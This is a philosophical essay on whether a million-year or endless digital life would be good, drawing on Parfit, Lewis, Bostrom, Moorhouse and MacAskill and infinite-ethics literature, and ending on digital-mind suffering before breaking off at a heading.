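Velleman could answer that he values hardship that leads to something, and that a dull century leading to nothing doesn't redeem anything. But Fletcher also describes children with fatal conditions who live only a few years. It seems better for those years to improve than to decline, even though such a life is too short for a story of struggle and reward. Fletcher explains this by arguing that welfare at the end of a life counts for more than welfare at other times. Learning that someone you loved died in pain is worse than learning that she once had an equally painful day in middle age.

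### What shape an endless life could have

None of these holist accounts extends easily to a life with no fixed end. If there is a best level of welfare that a mind can reach, the mind can keep improving only by smaller and smaller steps. Suppose Mara closes half of the remaining gap between her welfare and that level every century. She keeps improving, but after ten centuries the gap is less than a thousandth of its original size, and her welfare barely changes for the rest of her million years.

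On Fletcher's view, an infinite life has no final period to receive the extra weight. A mind that persists indefinitely will almost certainly stop one day, but perhaps because of a power failure on an otherwise ordinary day. In a life of a million years, that would be one day in 365 million, and it is hard to believe that one such day could matter much to the value of the whole life.

Velleman compares choosing when to die with deciding how to end a story. He sees some wisdom in the Greek statesman Solon's refusal to call the rich king Croesus happy without knowing how his life would turn out. Nobody could ever judge an endless life this way, because later events might still spoil its successes or redeem its failures. Velleman also thinks that by middle age a person's past leaves her only a few good ways of going on. Mara would have far longer than a human to find one, which could be an advantage.

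A stricter holist might say that a life needs an ending to have a good shape. Greene mentions this view and cites criticism of it by John Martin Fischer, who has suggested that an endless life could be more like a series of stories than a single novel. A marriage, for example, can fail and recover within fifty years, whatever happens in the following million. This is probably the best answer available to holists, but they still have to explain how the values of ten thousand good stories combine. If those values simply add up, holism is true of each story but not of the whole life.

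### The oyster and the composer

The British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart accepted that the value of a life adds up over time, and he followed this idea to a conclusion that most people find absurd. He compared a rich human life lasting a million years with the life of an oyster-like creature that has hardly any consciousness and very slightly more pleasure than pain. McTaggart thought the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough, and eventually a million times better if it went on longer still (Kraut 2017, *Oysters and Experience Machines*).

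Roger Crisp gave a more vivid version of the case in his 1997 book on Mill. An angel offers a soul a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster, whose only pleasure is like floating very drunk in a warm bath. The soul asks for Haydn. The angel can't get rid of the oyster life, so it says Haydn will die at 77 but the oyster can live as long as the soul likes.

Suppose that each year of Haydn's life is worth 1,000 and each year of the oyster's is worth 1. Haydn's 77 years are then worth 77,000, so the oyster's life is worth more once it passes 77,000 years. A digital mind running at 1,000 times human speed could live that long in 77 calendar years, the same as Haydn's lifespan. Anyone who adds up value this way must also give a dying composer the strange advice to choose 100,000 subjective years in the drunken bath over thirty more years of work.

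Some people accept this. The blog post *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32* discusses Crisp's example and concludes that the oyster's life is better by orders of magnitude, and that the case for choosing it is as strong as any argument in philosophy. This view has the merit of simplicity. If one mildly pleasant day is good for the oyster, and the next is just as good, it isn't obvious why later days should stop adding value.

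In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), Derek Parfit imagines choosing between the Century of Ecstasy, another hundred years of extremely high quality, and the Drab Eternity, a life that goes on for ever and is always barely worth living. Nothing in the Drab Eternity is bad, but its only good things are muzak and potatoes. Each day adds the same small amount of value, so the total grows without limit and must eventually exceed the finite value of the Century. Parfit nevertheless claims that the Century would give him a better life, and that no amount of what the Drab Eternity offers could be as good for him.

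Parfit therefore denies that all good things lie on one scale, and so does Kraut. Kraut compares McTaggart's oyster to a student who writes only C papers. However many he hands in, he never becomes a better student than one with a few A papers. Kraut says there is no need to explain why higher goods have this priority, because people who have experienced both kinds of good can tell that they do.

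In a chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*, Kraut still holds that we should judge a life by adding the good and subtracting the bad, so long as we recognise two orders of value, and that good things keep their value over time. He also thinks a life's story matters only when it affects experience, so he disagrees with Velleman as well as McTaggart.

Parfit himself saw the main difficulty with a view like this. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, someone else is nearly as good as Haydn, and the series continues down to muzak, even though Mozart and muzak seem to belong to different categories. Suppose Mara can repeatedly exchange her life for one that is a tenth less good per year but twice as long. Most people would take the first exchange, and each exchange multiplies the total value of her life by 1.8. After 44 exchanges, each year is worth less than 1 percent of what a year was worth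 at the start, and she has about 18 trillion times as many years. If she started with the Century of Ecstasy, she now has something very like the Drab Eternity.

Anyone who prefers the Century must accept either that at least one of those exchanges made Mara's life worse or that, as the philosopher Larry Temkin has argued, a chain of improvements can lead to something worse than the starting point. Both are hard to believe. Parfit concedes that most of us, choosing for our own futures, would not rank the best things above any amount of what is nearly as good. Still, the preference for the Century over muzak and potatoes is at least as firm as the principles that count against it, and giving it up just because nobody can say which exchange made her life worse would be rash.

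### Whether more of the same adds anything

The oyster would also lose if its later years were worth less to it than its earlier ones. Kraut considers whether its pleasure might stop being good for it after a certain time, or whether each year might add a little less value than the year before, so that the total approaches a limit.

Suppose every year is worth 0.1 percent less than the previous one. An oyster whose first year is worth 1 can then never accumulate more than 1,000, even if it lives forever, while Haydn's 77 years are still worth about 74,000. A different rule sets no limit. If the second year is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the oyster's total eventually passes any number. Haydn's life is then worth about 4,900, but the oyster would need a number of years with more than 2,000 digits to match it, so in practice this rule also limits the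 value of any life that could actually happen.

A rule like this is harder to accept in Mara's case. At a discount of 0.1 percent a year, a happy year at the age of 10,000 is worth less than a twenty-thousandth of her first. The rule implies that stopping a careless technician from deleting her would do her almost no good, even though she enjoys her garden as much as she ever did. A defender of the rule has to explain why the same enjoyment should benefit her so much less.

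Ben Bramble's explanation, as Greene reports it, is that repeated pleasures add nothing to lifetime welfare. On this view, most of the Drab Eternity's value comes before the potatoes become familiar, and a billion years of unvarying bliss are worth little more than their beginning.

Those results are attractive, but the view assigns little value to ordinary habits. It implies that if a man has enjoyed the same coffee every morning for forty years, the coffee did not improve his life on most of those mornings. Bramble could fairly reply that the man's life would hardly have gone worse with one coffee fewer, but that is harder to say about ten thousand fewer.

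David Blumenfeld gives similar importance to what he calls "real novelty". He argues that once it has run out, a person could reasonably choose to stop living. Greene notes that neither view implies that continuing makes a life worse, so they limit how much a long life can be worth without giving anyone a reason to avoid it. He suspects that belief in an upper limit often comes from unfounded worries about boredom. That may be true of some people, but Bramble's view doesn't depend on boredom. Greene's professor, who forgets old meals and finds them delicious again, isn't bored, but she may not be having any new pleasures. If what matters is whether she has had the pleasure before, forgetting it makes no difference.

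In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks whether very long lives would use up what is interesting. He imagines a "solved world" in which machines do everything useful better than people can, and people can alter their own natures at will. He jokes that his lectures probably can't interest his students as much as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. The first few years of life are full of new experiences, and a mind might never learn so much so quickly again.

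Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes Bostrom's response to the worry that people would run out of new art. AI systems could produce works faster than anyone could get through them, but Bostrom is unsure whether the space of possible art would run out. He suggests that people who ran short could adjust their standards of what is interesting and learn to appreciate finer distinctions. He also compares a society that can develop no further to a living kaleidoscope, which follows fixed rules and stays within fixed bounds but never runs out of patterns.

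Simple arithmetic supports him up to a point. A memory of only a million bits has 2 to the power of a million possible states, a number with about 301,000 digits. A finite mind that lived for ever and never grew would eventually have to repeat itself, but even trillions of years would not bring it close to exhausting its possible states. The danger is instead that the remaining differences might stop mattering. Two kaleidoscope patterns can differ in every detail and still give someone who has seen a billion of them nothing new to appreciate. Changing her standards would restore the feeling of novelty, but if Blumenfeld is right that the novelty must be real, it is unclear whether the new standards would reveal something of value or just be easier to satisfy.

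Bostrom's other answer is that the value of some goods doesn't depend on novelty. The 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on someone's 200th birthday, may be worth no less to her than one she drank a century earlier, even if decades of study have exhausted Shakespeare for her. This contradicts Bramble, and Bostrom is more believable about small comforts. But a life with only such comforts left is close to the Drab Eternity, so his reply shows that the later years can still have some value, but not that they have much.

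Bostrom is optimistic overall, partly because intense pleasure and beauty might make up for whatever meaning such lives lack. Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, objects that this depends on how to weigh different sources of value against each other, which Bostrom doesn't explain. The same problem arises when judging whether a longer life is better. If Mara's interest fades but her comfort doesn't, nobody can say how good her hundred-thousandth year is without knowing how to weigh comfort against interest.

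### Whether one person lives the whole of it

So far, we have assumed that all the years belong to the same individual. Williams thought this required a constant character. David Lewis instead asked what follows if a very long life changes someone as much as ordinary lives change us.

In his 1976 paper "Survival and Identity", Lewis imagines the biblical Methuselah gradually losing his memories over a life of 969 years. At 150, he has hardly any memories from before he was 20, and at 200, he has hardly any from before he was 70. When he dies, he remembers almost nothing from before his 839th year. His opinions and ambitions fade at a similar rate, and he learns not to make plans too far ahead.

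Lewis thought of a person as made up of temporary stages, much as a road is made up of stretches, with memory and character linking the stages together. For simplicity, he supposed that the links are strong enough for two stages to belong to one person if the stages are no more than 137 years apart, and too weak if they are further apart. Every stretch of 137 years is then a complete person. One person lasts from Methuselah's birth until he is 137, another from his first birthday until he is 138, and others begin at every moment in between. Infinitely many of these persons overlap, but those that exist at any given moment share a single stage, so a visitor would meet only one man. Seven of them fit end to end into Methuselah's life, with ten years left over, and about 7,300 would fit into a million-year life.

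Greene also describes Theodore Sider's alternative to Lewis's account, in which a person is a single stage and earlier and later stages are its counterparts. On this view, Methuselah at 900 is not even a counterpart of Methuselah at 20. Many other philosophers require only an unbroken chain of links, which the fading memory Greene describes would preserve. They can say that Mara lives for a million years, even if her first and last centuries have nothing in common.

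Parfit thought that this dispute mattered less than it seems. *How To Be Good*, a profile of him, sums up his view as the claim that personal identity is not what matters. He argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is how the stages of a life are related psychologically. Direct connections such as memories, intentions and traits can be many or few, so connectedness comes in degrees, and Lewis's sudden break at 137 years is a simplification, as Lewis recognised. In an earlier paper, Parfit imagined beings with everlasting bodies whose minds change gradually. They use "I" only for the parts of their lives to which they are most closely connected, and call the remote future parts their "descendant selves".

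For an emulation, the first break might come much sooner, at the moment of copying. Ulatowski (2026), in *Do digital immortals dream of offline afterlives?*, argues that nobody could live a person's life indefinitely as a digital replica. An exact replica of a mortal starts with thoughts and memories that are all about offline things, from weddings and the birth of children to breakfast on a particular day in 1987. To go on living that person's life, the replica has to understand those thoughts and memories, and for that it must know what it is like to have a living body. Ulatowski thinks it can't know this, because embodied life would be what L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, one so different from anything the digital mind has known that it can't grasp it beforehand.

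This argument is partly right about the first years of an emulation. Mara might long for the smell of wet soil, and if she wants real soil, even endless virtual gardens might not satisfy her. But memory seems to matter more than the argument implies. Someone who loses her sight at forty can still remember what red looks like. If copying preserves the mental states that make up such a memory, Mara can know about her body in the same way. If it doesn't, the problem is with the copying, because she isn't an exact replica in the relevant sense. Engineers could also give her a simulated body.

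The share of Mara's memories that concern her offline life would also shrink over time. By her first evening, she already remembers a day spent online. If her memories faded like Methuselah's, then after a century and a half hardly any would be about her biological life. She might no longer be the original Mara by then, but the cause would be ordinary forgetting, which would have the same effect on a human who lived that long. Ulatowski's argument also doesn't apply to AI systems, since they have no embodied past to misunderstand.

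### What changes if the answer is thousands of persons

The number of persons makes no difference if we simply add up the value of each moment. A million years worth 1 each total a million, whether one mind lives them all or 7,300 persons live them in turn. We have to add up moments rather than lives because Lewis's persons overlap, so adding up their separate lives would count the same happy afternoon infinitely many times.

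The count matters greatly to Mara's decision whether to accept the million years. If Lewis's cut-off applies to her, at most 137 of them will be hers. If her connections to the future weaken gradually instead, she might care about each year in proportion to how much of her present self survives in it. If that proportion halves every fifty years, all her future years together, even if there are infinitely many, matter to her as much as about 72 years of being fully herself. The offer is still good, but only about as good as one more human lifetime. For a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, 137 subjective years pass in fifty days, so under Lewis's cut-off a million calendar years would contain about 7.3 million persons.

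This also gives some people a new reason to prefer the Century of Ecstasy. Someone closely connected to the chooser would live the whole Century, while distant successors would live nearly all of the Drab Eternity. Yet a life of muzak and potatoes might change a person so little that he could still be much like the chooser after ten thousand years. This reasoning applies better to McTaggart's oyster. As Kraut suggests, the oyster has no conception of itself as something that lasts, so it may have a good moment now and another later without ever having more good over time.

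Holists, too, have to judge the shape of a life over a shorter span. A triumph in Mara's five-thousandth century can't redeem a struggle in her first if the woman who triumphs is somebody else. That would solve the problem of the endless story, since each person would have a beginning and an end, although the end would be too gradual for anyone to notice.

Bramble's and Blumenfeld's limits would start afresh with each person. The coffee that Mara first drank nine hundred years ago is a new pleasure for a successor who has never had it. A mind that keeps complete records and a stable character has the best claim to be one individual for a million years, but it can experience each pleasure as new only once. A mind that forgets and changes can keep finding things new, but the people who enjoy them will be less and less like the one who first agreed to go on. Greene's fading memory falls between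 the two, because many theories hold that a lasting character, as well as memory, helps make someone the same person over time. Mara's operators could let her choose how fast to forget. If she mainly wanted to live the extra years herself, she would have reason to choose a slower rate than someone who only wanted those years to be good.

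## How can a whole future of such lives be given a value?

Even if a million years would be good for Mara, a future full of minds like hers might not be the best use of the computers, because the same hardware could run far more minds for a century each. Population ethicists, who study how to compare populations of different sizes, disagree about which future would be better, and very long lives make their disagreements much larger.

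### Measuring a future by a gamble

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) assigns values to futures by comparing them with gambles. Near-term extinction, with no worthwhile successor to humanity, has a value of 0. A "best feasible" future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. Any other future gets its value from the gamble that would be exactly as good as having that future for certain. If a guaranteed future of digital minds is as good as a 30 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 percent chance of extinction, its value is 0.3. The paper calls a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5 and a "eutopia" if its value is above 0.9.

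This method takes a moral view's judgments about which gambles to accept as given and turns them into numbers. It works only if the view can compare any two options and ranks gambles consistently. The numbers also combine how good a future is with attitudes to risk. Suppose a woman would rather keep a pleasant future than toss a coin between the best feasible one and extinction. By this measure she values the pleasant future at more than half of the best, but she may simply dislike betting the whole species on a coin.

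Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the measure to a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, the natural world has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. Most people would probably not trade this for a coin toss that might end in extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill take that reaction seriously, but they conclude that a future this pleasant could still miss most of the value that was possible.

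### Easygoing and fussy views

They call a moral view easygoing if a wide range of futures come close to the best on that view, and fussy if only a narrow range do. To make this precise, they imagine that humanity survives but nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about what is best. A view is fussy if fewer than about 1 percent of the resulting futures would be mostly great on that view.

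On the total view, a population's value is the sum of its members' welfare, so size matters a great deal and few possible futures come close to the best. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal civilisation that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. On this view, a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this looks fanatical.

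An obvious remedy is to cap the value that a future can have, so that a hundred billion happy people already achieve most of the maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that if the cap applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Within that small range, each additional happy life adds almost the same value, so the capped view behaves like the total view.

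The cap could instead apply to the difference humanity makes, but then it matters how goods and bads combine. Suppose one solar system of happy lives gets halfway to a cap on goods, and an equal cap applies separately to bads. In a civilisation that fills every reachable star, one solar system of misery would then cancel half of all the good the rest could ever do. If the cap applies to goods minus bads, a million galaxies of misery balanced by a million galaxies of happiness are worth no more than extinction, but, oddly, adding one happy solar system makes the whole future mostly great.

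Fussiness depends on how the factors that make a future good combine, as well as on size. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that a low score on one makes the total value low. In a model with five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the factors average 0.5 but their product averages about 0.03. A civilisation of contented million-year minds could have little value on this view if they were all copies of one person, because it would lack diversity. But it is a moral question whether diversity multiplies the value of happiness or adds to it, and a hedonist would say that it does neither.

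The argument gives good reason to doubt that comfort and freedom alone provide nearly everything worth having. But common-sense utopia may still be desirable, because even one ten-thousandth of an astronomical value can be an enormous improvement on extinction. Someone who is sure that common-sense utopia is close to the best possible future might treat the argument as evidence against the formulas.

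Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider people who are unsure which view is right. In their illustration, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded ones. Someone who trusts all three equally can average the scores to get a little over 0.53, which makes the future mostly great. But averaging this way means treating the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the gap matters more on the unbounded view under the most plausible ways of comparing the views, which lowers the score of common-sense utopia.

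### A few long lives or many short ones

Future people could get the length of lives wrong without noticing. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a future might contain a few extraordinarily long-lived beings, or mostly digital beings that run for a single task and then stop. Suppose a civilisation has enough computing power for a trillion mind-years, and every mind enjoys one unit of welfare a year. In future A, it runs a million minds for a million years each, and in future B, ten billion minds for a hundred years each.

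| How to value the future | A: few long lives | B: many short lives |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Total, if lifetime welfare is the square root of length | 1 billion | 100 billion |
| Total above a critical level of 150 per life | 999.85 billion | −500 billion |
| Average lifetime welfare | 1 million | 100 |

On the total view the two futures are equally good, because it doesn't matter how the years are divided among minds. That changes if later years add less to a life than earlier ones, as Bramble and others have argued. Under the square-root rule, a million-year life is worth 1,000 and a hundred-year life is worth 10. Each mind in A lives 10,000 times as long as a mind in B but has only 100 times the welfare, so A is worth 1 percent as much as B.

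On critical-level views, a life makes the world better only if its lifetime welfare exceeds a set level, and only the excess counts. To value a whole future, the level is subtracted from total welfare once for each life. At a level of 150 units, this takes 150 million from A's total and 1.5 trillion from B's, which is more than all the welfare in B. At a level of 50, B would be worth 500 billion, still only half as much as A.

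The total view implies that for any population of excellent lives, there is a better one in which every life is barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and Tarsney and Thomas (2020) explain in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that some philosophers adopt a critical level to avoid it. But at a critical level of 150, a future in which ten billion minds are happy for a century is worse than extinction. It is also far worse than a future containing only a million wretched minds, each with a lifetime welfare of −100, because those minds subtract only 250 million.

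On the average view, A is 10,000 times as good as B, but so is a future containing a single million-year mind and nobody else. Philosophers who dislike that result have proposed variable-value views. The simplest version multiplies the average by a number that rises with population size but gradually levels off. B has 10,000 times as many minds as A, but its multiplier is at most 10,000 times as large, so A is always at least as good as B.

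Most of these results depend on where one life ends and another begins. If David Lewis's illustrative limit of 137 years is right, each million-year mind in A contains about 7,300 successive persons. A then has 7.3 billion persons with 137 units each, all below the critical level of 150, and its value falls from nearly a trillion to about minus 95 billion. Its average welfare falls from 10,000 times that of the other future to less than 1.4 times. The plain total doesn't change. Tarsney and Thomas note that weighting individuals by lifespan seems natural to anyone who thinks that stages of lives matter more than whole lives. With that weighting, the average is one unit per year in both futures, so they tie.

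I think the total view's indifference is easier to defend here than the huge margins on the other views, because those margins depend on a boundary between persons that may not be sharp. But

 the total view also leaves out something that many people care about, which is that B contains ten billion deaths and A only a million. If each death were bad in itself, by as little as 10 units, B would lose 100 billion and A only 10 million.

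### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Economic pressure might favour something like B. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) observe that an owner who deletes an outdated digital mind can immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition, so very short lives could become normal. Their main concern is how much welfare each mind could get from its share of the hardware. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at this a super-beneficiary. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imagined creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism would require sacrificing everyone to it.

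Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. Some depend on digital minds needing fewer resources than humans. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Faster hardware would also give a mind more subjective years per calendar year.

Other ways concern the quality of experience. Evolution made pleasures brief and limited them through hunger, boredom and tolerance. It may also have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal matters as much. Engineers wouldn't have to copy that imbalance. They could also build minds with desires that are very easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. Few people would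 envy such a mind, and a desire theorist who agrees has to explain why satisfying that desire doesn't count toward its well-being.

The size of the minds matters too. A civilisation gets the most welfare from vast numbers of tiny minds if welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed to build a bigger mind, and from a few giant minds if it grows faster. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a strange coincidence if human-sized minds were the best use of resources. This makes the assumption of one unit a year in A and B seem doubtful. On the total view, a redesign that doubled every mind's yearly welfare would matter more than any choice between long and short lives.

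Humans could do badly in such a future, because super-beneficiaries would have a strong claim to the resources we use. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of all resources and humans get 0.01 percent. On the total view, this is about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it more than 90 percent as good as keeping everything, since digital minds would make the economy so much larger. But Shulman and Bostrom admit that the compromise would be hard to maintain with humans so heavily outnumbered.

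### How lives outside the choice affect the ranking

On the average view, the ranking of A and B can depend on creatures that neither future affects. Tarsney and Thomas call these creatures the background population. Suppose there are *N* of them with an average lifetime welfare of *c*, and a future adds *n* minds whose welfare adds up to *T*. The new average is

*c* + (*T* − *nc*) / (*N* + *n*)

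If *N* is much larger than *n*, the denominator is almost the same whichever future we choose. The ranking then depends on *T* − *nc*, which is the formula for a critical-level view with the level set at *c*. Tarsney and Thomas prove that the average view and variable-value views both converge to this critical-level view as the background population grows. They also show that several egalitarian views come to behave like views that add up welfare while giving priority to the worse off.

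Background lives can change how the average view ranks A and B. With no background lives, A wins by 10,000 to 1. With more than a trillion averaging −1, B wins, because its ten billion minds raise the overall average more. If the background average is slightly above zero, A stays ahead.

Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that about 660 quadrillion mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. They suspect that the average welfare of wild animals is very close to zero and, at least on a hedonic view, probably negative. An average of only −0.001 would be enough to make B better on the average view. So someone who accepts that view may need to know whether the lives of prehistoric mammals were slightly good or slightly bad before choosing how long digital minds should live. Tarsney and Thomas add that if advanced alien civilisations make up most of the background population,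 its average welfare could be almost anything.

A defender of the average view could count only the lives in the part of the universe that a choice can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the appealing idea of making the world as a whole better. It also means that two people with the same values and information can work against each other, because they choose at different times and so leave out different lives. These are good objections, but the convergence still requires the background to be much larger than the population at stake. If a digital civilisation contained more minds than all the animals that have ever lived on Earth, those animals would no longer be a large enough background.

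### A small chance of an enormous life

Some people reject all these sums because they think an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and that nobody benefits from being created. On this view, the far future seems to matter only if people alive today live to see it. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue in *Prudential Longtermism* that a few might, and that most of the expected welfare of some living people may lie more than a century away. In the strong version of their claim, the far future matters overwhelmingly more for these people than the next hundred years, which they take to require at least 10,000 times as many expected years of life after that century as within it.

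A cure for ageing would not be enough for the strong version. People who never aged would live about 770 years on average if their death rate stayed at that of 30-year-old Americans, about 0.13 percent a year. If the chance of such a cure were above 8 percent, a 30-year-old could expect more years beyond the next century than within it, but far fewer than 10,000 times as many.

A single emulation is also not enough if its links to the original person fade, because even an endless life would then matter to that person only as much as a limited number of years. To reach the factor of 10,000, the emulation would have to keep 99.9999 percent of its psychology from each year to the next.

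Gustafsson and Kosonen therefore rely on copies. Suppose a woman can have one emulation that lives happily for four years, or two that live equally happily for three years each. They argue that the two are better for her. Adding a second emulation that lives for one year to the four-year one shouldn't make things worse for her, since the first still gives her everything it did before. If the first is then shortened by a year and the second lengthened by two, she gains more than she loses and has two emulations with three years each. If this is right, her expected welfare grows with every copy, and copies can make more copies. Someone who thinks the woman has a special interest in there being only one of her will reject the first step.

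Suppose she expects to live another 50 years, and her copies have a one-in-a-million chance of enjoying a trillion years between them, all fully connected to her. Her expected gain is a million years, 20,000 times her remaining natural life. On this reckoning, an action that raised the chance to two in a million would be worth more to her than the rest of her natural life.

Many people see that as a reason to reject the calculation. It seems fanatical to let such an unlikely outcome decide how someone should live, especially when nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from one in a billion. Gustafsson and Kosonen answer that people who violate expected utility theory are vulnerable to money pumps, which are series of trades that a person accepts one by one but that leave her worse off than when she started.

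This reply doesn't rule out a cap on how much welfare one person can have, because someone can apply a cap and still follow expected utility theory. If nothing could be worth more to the woman than 10,000 good years, the one-in-a-million chance would add less than four good days to her expected welfare. A cap has a drawback here, as it did for whole futures, because beyond some point saving her from deletion would do her almost no good. But a cap is at least as believable as the claim that she should organise her life around a one-in-a-million chance.

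Without a cap, the expected value of humanity's future may be undefined. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution with this result. One of his comparisons is the Pasadena game, in which the possible wins and losses contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected value. These terms can add up to any total, depending on the order in which they are added. If the future is like that, people who rank options by expected total value can never say that one real option is better than another.

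### What happens to the sums if a life never ends

A mind with no fixed lifespan will almost certainly live for a finite time, but anyone who gives an endless life a nonzero chance has to include an infinite value in the calculation. One unit of welfare a year forever adds up to infinity, and so do two units a year. A century of torture at the start changes neither total. A 1 percent chance of such a life has the same infinite expected value as a 99 percent chance. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite ethics*, warns of "infinitarian paralysis", because no finite good anyone does can change an infinite total.

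The philosopher Peter Vallentyne proposed comparing running totals instead. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001) explains, one future is at least as valuable as another if its running total is at least as great at every time after some point. A life with two units a year is better than a life with one unit a year because its running total is higher from the first year onwards, even though both sums are infinite. The century of torture now counts too, because it leaves a life's running total permanently below that of an otherwise identical life without it.

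According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan generalised this idea in 1997 so that it would also work for people or regions of space, which may have no first member and no natural order. Their rule compares two worlds by adding up the value in a finite set of locations, then including more and more locations. Roughly, the first world is better if, from any starting set, there is a stage after which its total stays higher by at least some fixed amount, whichever locations are added next. This keeps ordinary addition for finite cases and avoids comparing infinite sums.

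A drawback of comparing running totals is that rearranging the same goods can change their value. Compare a life whose years are worth 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ... with one whose years are worth 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, .... The first is better on running totals because it is always one unit ahead from the second year. But both contain infinitely many good years and infinitely many empty ones, so rearranging the years of the second can produce the first. Forethought's *Evaluating the Infinite* develops sums in hyperreal numbers, which extend ordinary arithmetic to infinitely large quantities. These sums can also distinguish two units a year from one, but they too depend on the order of the terms.

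For one immortal mind this seems tolerable, since it lives through its years in a definite order. *Infinity in ethics* (Vallentyne and Rubio, 2019) treats this case separately from a world of infinitely many individuals who each have finite welfare. The second case is harder. *Infinite utility* (Cain, 1995) showed that one of two actions can be ahead at every time even though every individual does better under the other.

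Suppose infinitely many digital minds, numbered from one, are waiting in storage for their turn to run. Under the first plan, mind number *n* runs in year *n* and gets one unit of welfare. Under the second, it runs in year 3*n* and gets two. After 300 years, the first plan has produced 300 units and the second only 200, and the first stays ahead for ever. Yet every mind gets twice as much under the second plan. Wilkinson (2020) finds that no view can accept both that a world is better if every region of space and time contains more value and that a world is better if every person has more value. He keeps the first claim, because he thinks the second leaves too many realistic cases impossible to compare. Anyone who thinks welfare matters because it is good for someone will find that hard to accept, since none of these minds has any reason to prefer the first plan.

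Running totals can also help with probabilities, if we add up the expected welfare of each year instead of multiplying a probability by infinity. A 99 percent chance of an endless life then ranks above a 1 percent chance. But a one-in-a-trillion chance of an endless life at one unit of welfare a year still ranks above a guaranteed million years at the same level, because its running total becomes larger after a billion billion years and stays larger.

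## What if an unending life goes badly?

These sums mostly rest on the assumption that the extra years are good. If every year of Mara's life were slightly bad, the same arithmetic would count against keeping her alive, and in an endless life her running total would fall without limit. Human suffering stops when the body dies, but an emulation that never ages and always has a backup could stay in a bad state for as long as its hardware runs.

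A digital mind's operators might also be slow to notice its distress. Suppose a faulty update puts Mara in constant distress at six on a Friday evening, and a technician finds the fault at eight on Monday morning. If Mara runs at 1,000 times human speed, she will have been in distress for about seven years. A thousand copies of her with the same update would have experienced a total of about 7,000 years of distress. If nobody found the fault for a century, the total would be 100 million years.

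### How digital minds could come to suffer

Digital minds could end up suffering more than all the animals and people that have ever lived. If they are cheap to make, they might vastly outnumber living creatures. If they are fast, a fairly small number of them might have more bad experiences than all the brains in history combined. They might also be capable of worse suffering than any we know of, since animal brains are a small sample of possible minds and probably don't include those that can suffer most. In the extreme case, a single short-lived system could suffer so badly that its pain mattered more than all other pain in the world, which would make it the opposite of Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries. Counting the machines wouldn't reveal the scale of the problem, because nobody knows how many subjects one AI system supports. *From cacophony to hierarchy* takes that question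 from the philosopher David Chalmers.

In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) suggests that companies would have a commercial reason to build AI systems that suffer if suffering made them learn faster. A system that feels bad when it fails, and can't switch the feeling off, has a strong motive to learn in almost any situation.

Metzinger lists four conditions that a system must meet before it can suffer. It must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences what happens as happening to it. Some states in that model must be bad, in the sense that the system wants them to end. Finally, it must be unable to experience the model as a model, so that the pain seems real and its own. If engineers could reliably prevent any one of these conditions, the system would not suffer. They might, for example, build a mind that noticed its frustrated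 preferences but didn't identify with them.

However, blocking suffering in this way could also remove much of what was supposed to make Mara's life worth extending. If she no longer experienced any desire as hers, it is hard to see how wanting to finish her book could give her a reason to go on.

Engineers could instead leave the capacity for suffering in place and keep minds out of the states that cause it. They would then have to recognise suffering in a machine, and behaviour is a poor guide because even people can suffer without showing it. An argument from Chalmers may help with emulations. Suppose surgeons replace a man's brain with chips, a tenth at a time, while he looks at a red apple. Each chip does exactly what the neurons it replaces did. If the finished digital brain saw green, his experience would have to change noticeably at some step, and the surgeons could switch back and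 forth between the brain before that step and the brain after it. The apple would look red, then green, then red again, yet he would report no change, because his brain would be processing everything as before. It is hard to believe that a rational, attentive person could be so wrong about what he sees. If he couldn't be, the digital brain has roughly the same experiences as the human one, and the brain states that go with suffering in people would reveal suffering in the emulation.

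This is a reason to prefer emulations to AI systems made by machine learning, which probably have no such series of small steps connecting them to a human brain. But it weakens as a mind gets older. The argument covers only minds that still work as some possible human brain would, and after a few thousand years of learning and self-editing, Mara's may not. Even a well-meant change, such as removing her ability to feel pain, could mean the argument no longer covers her. The signs of suffering her operators watch for might then no longer mean what they used to.

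### A ban until 2050

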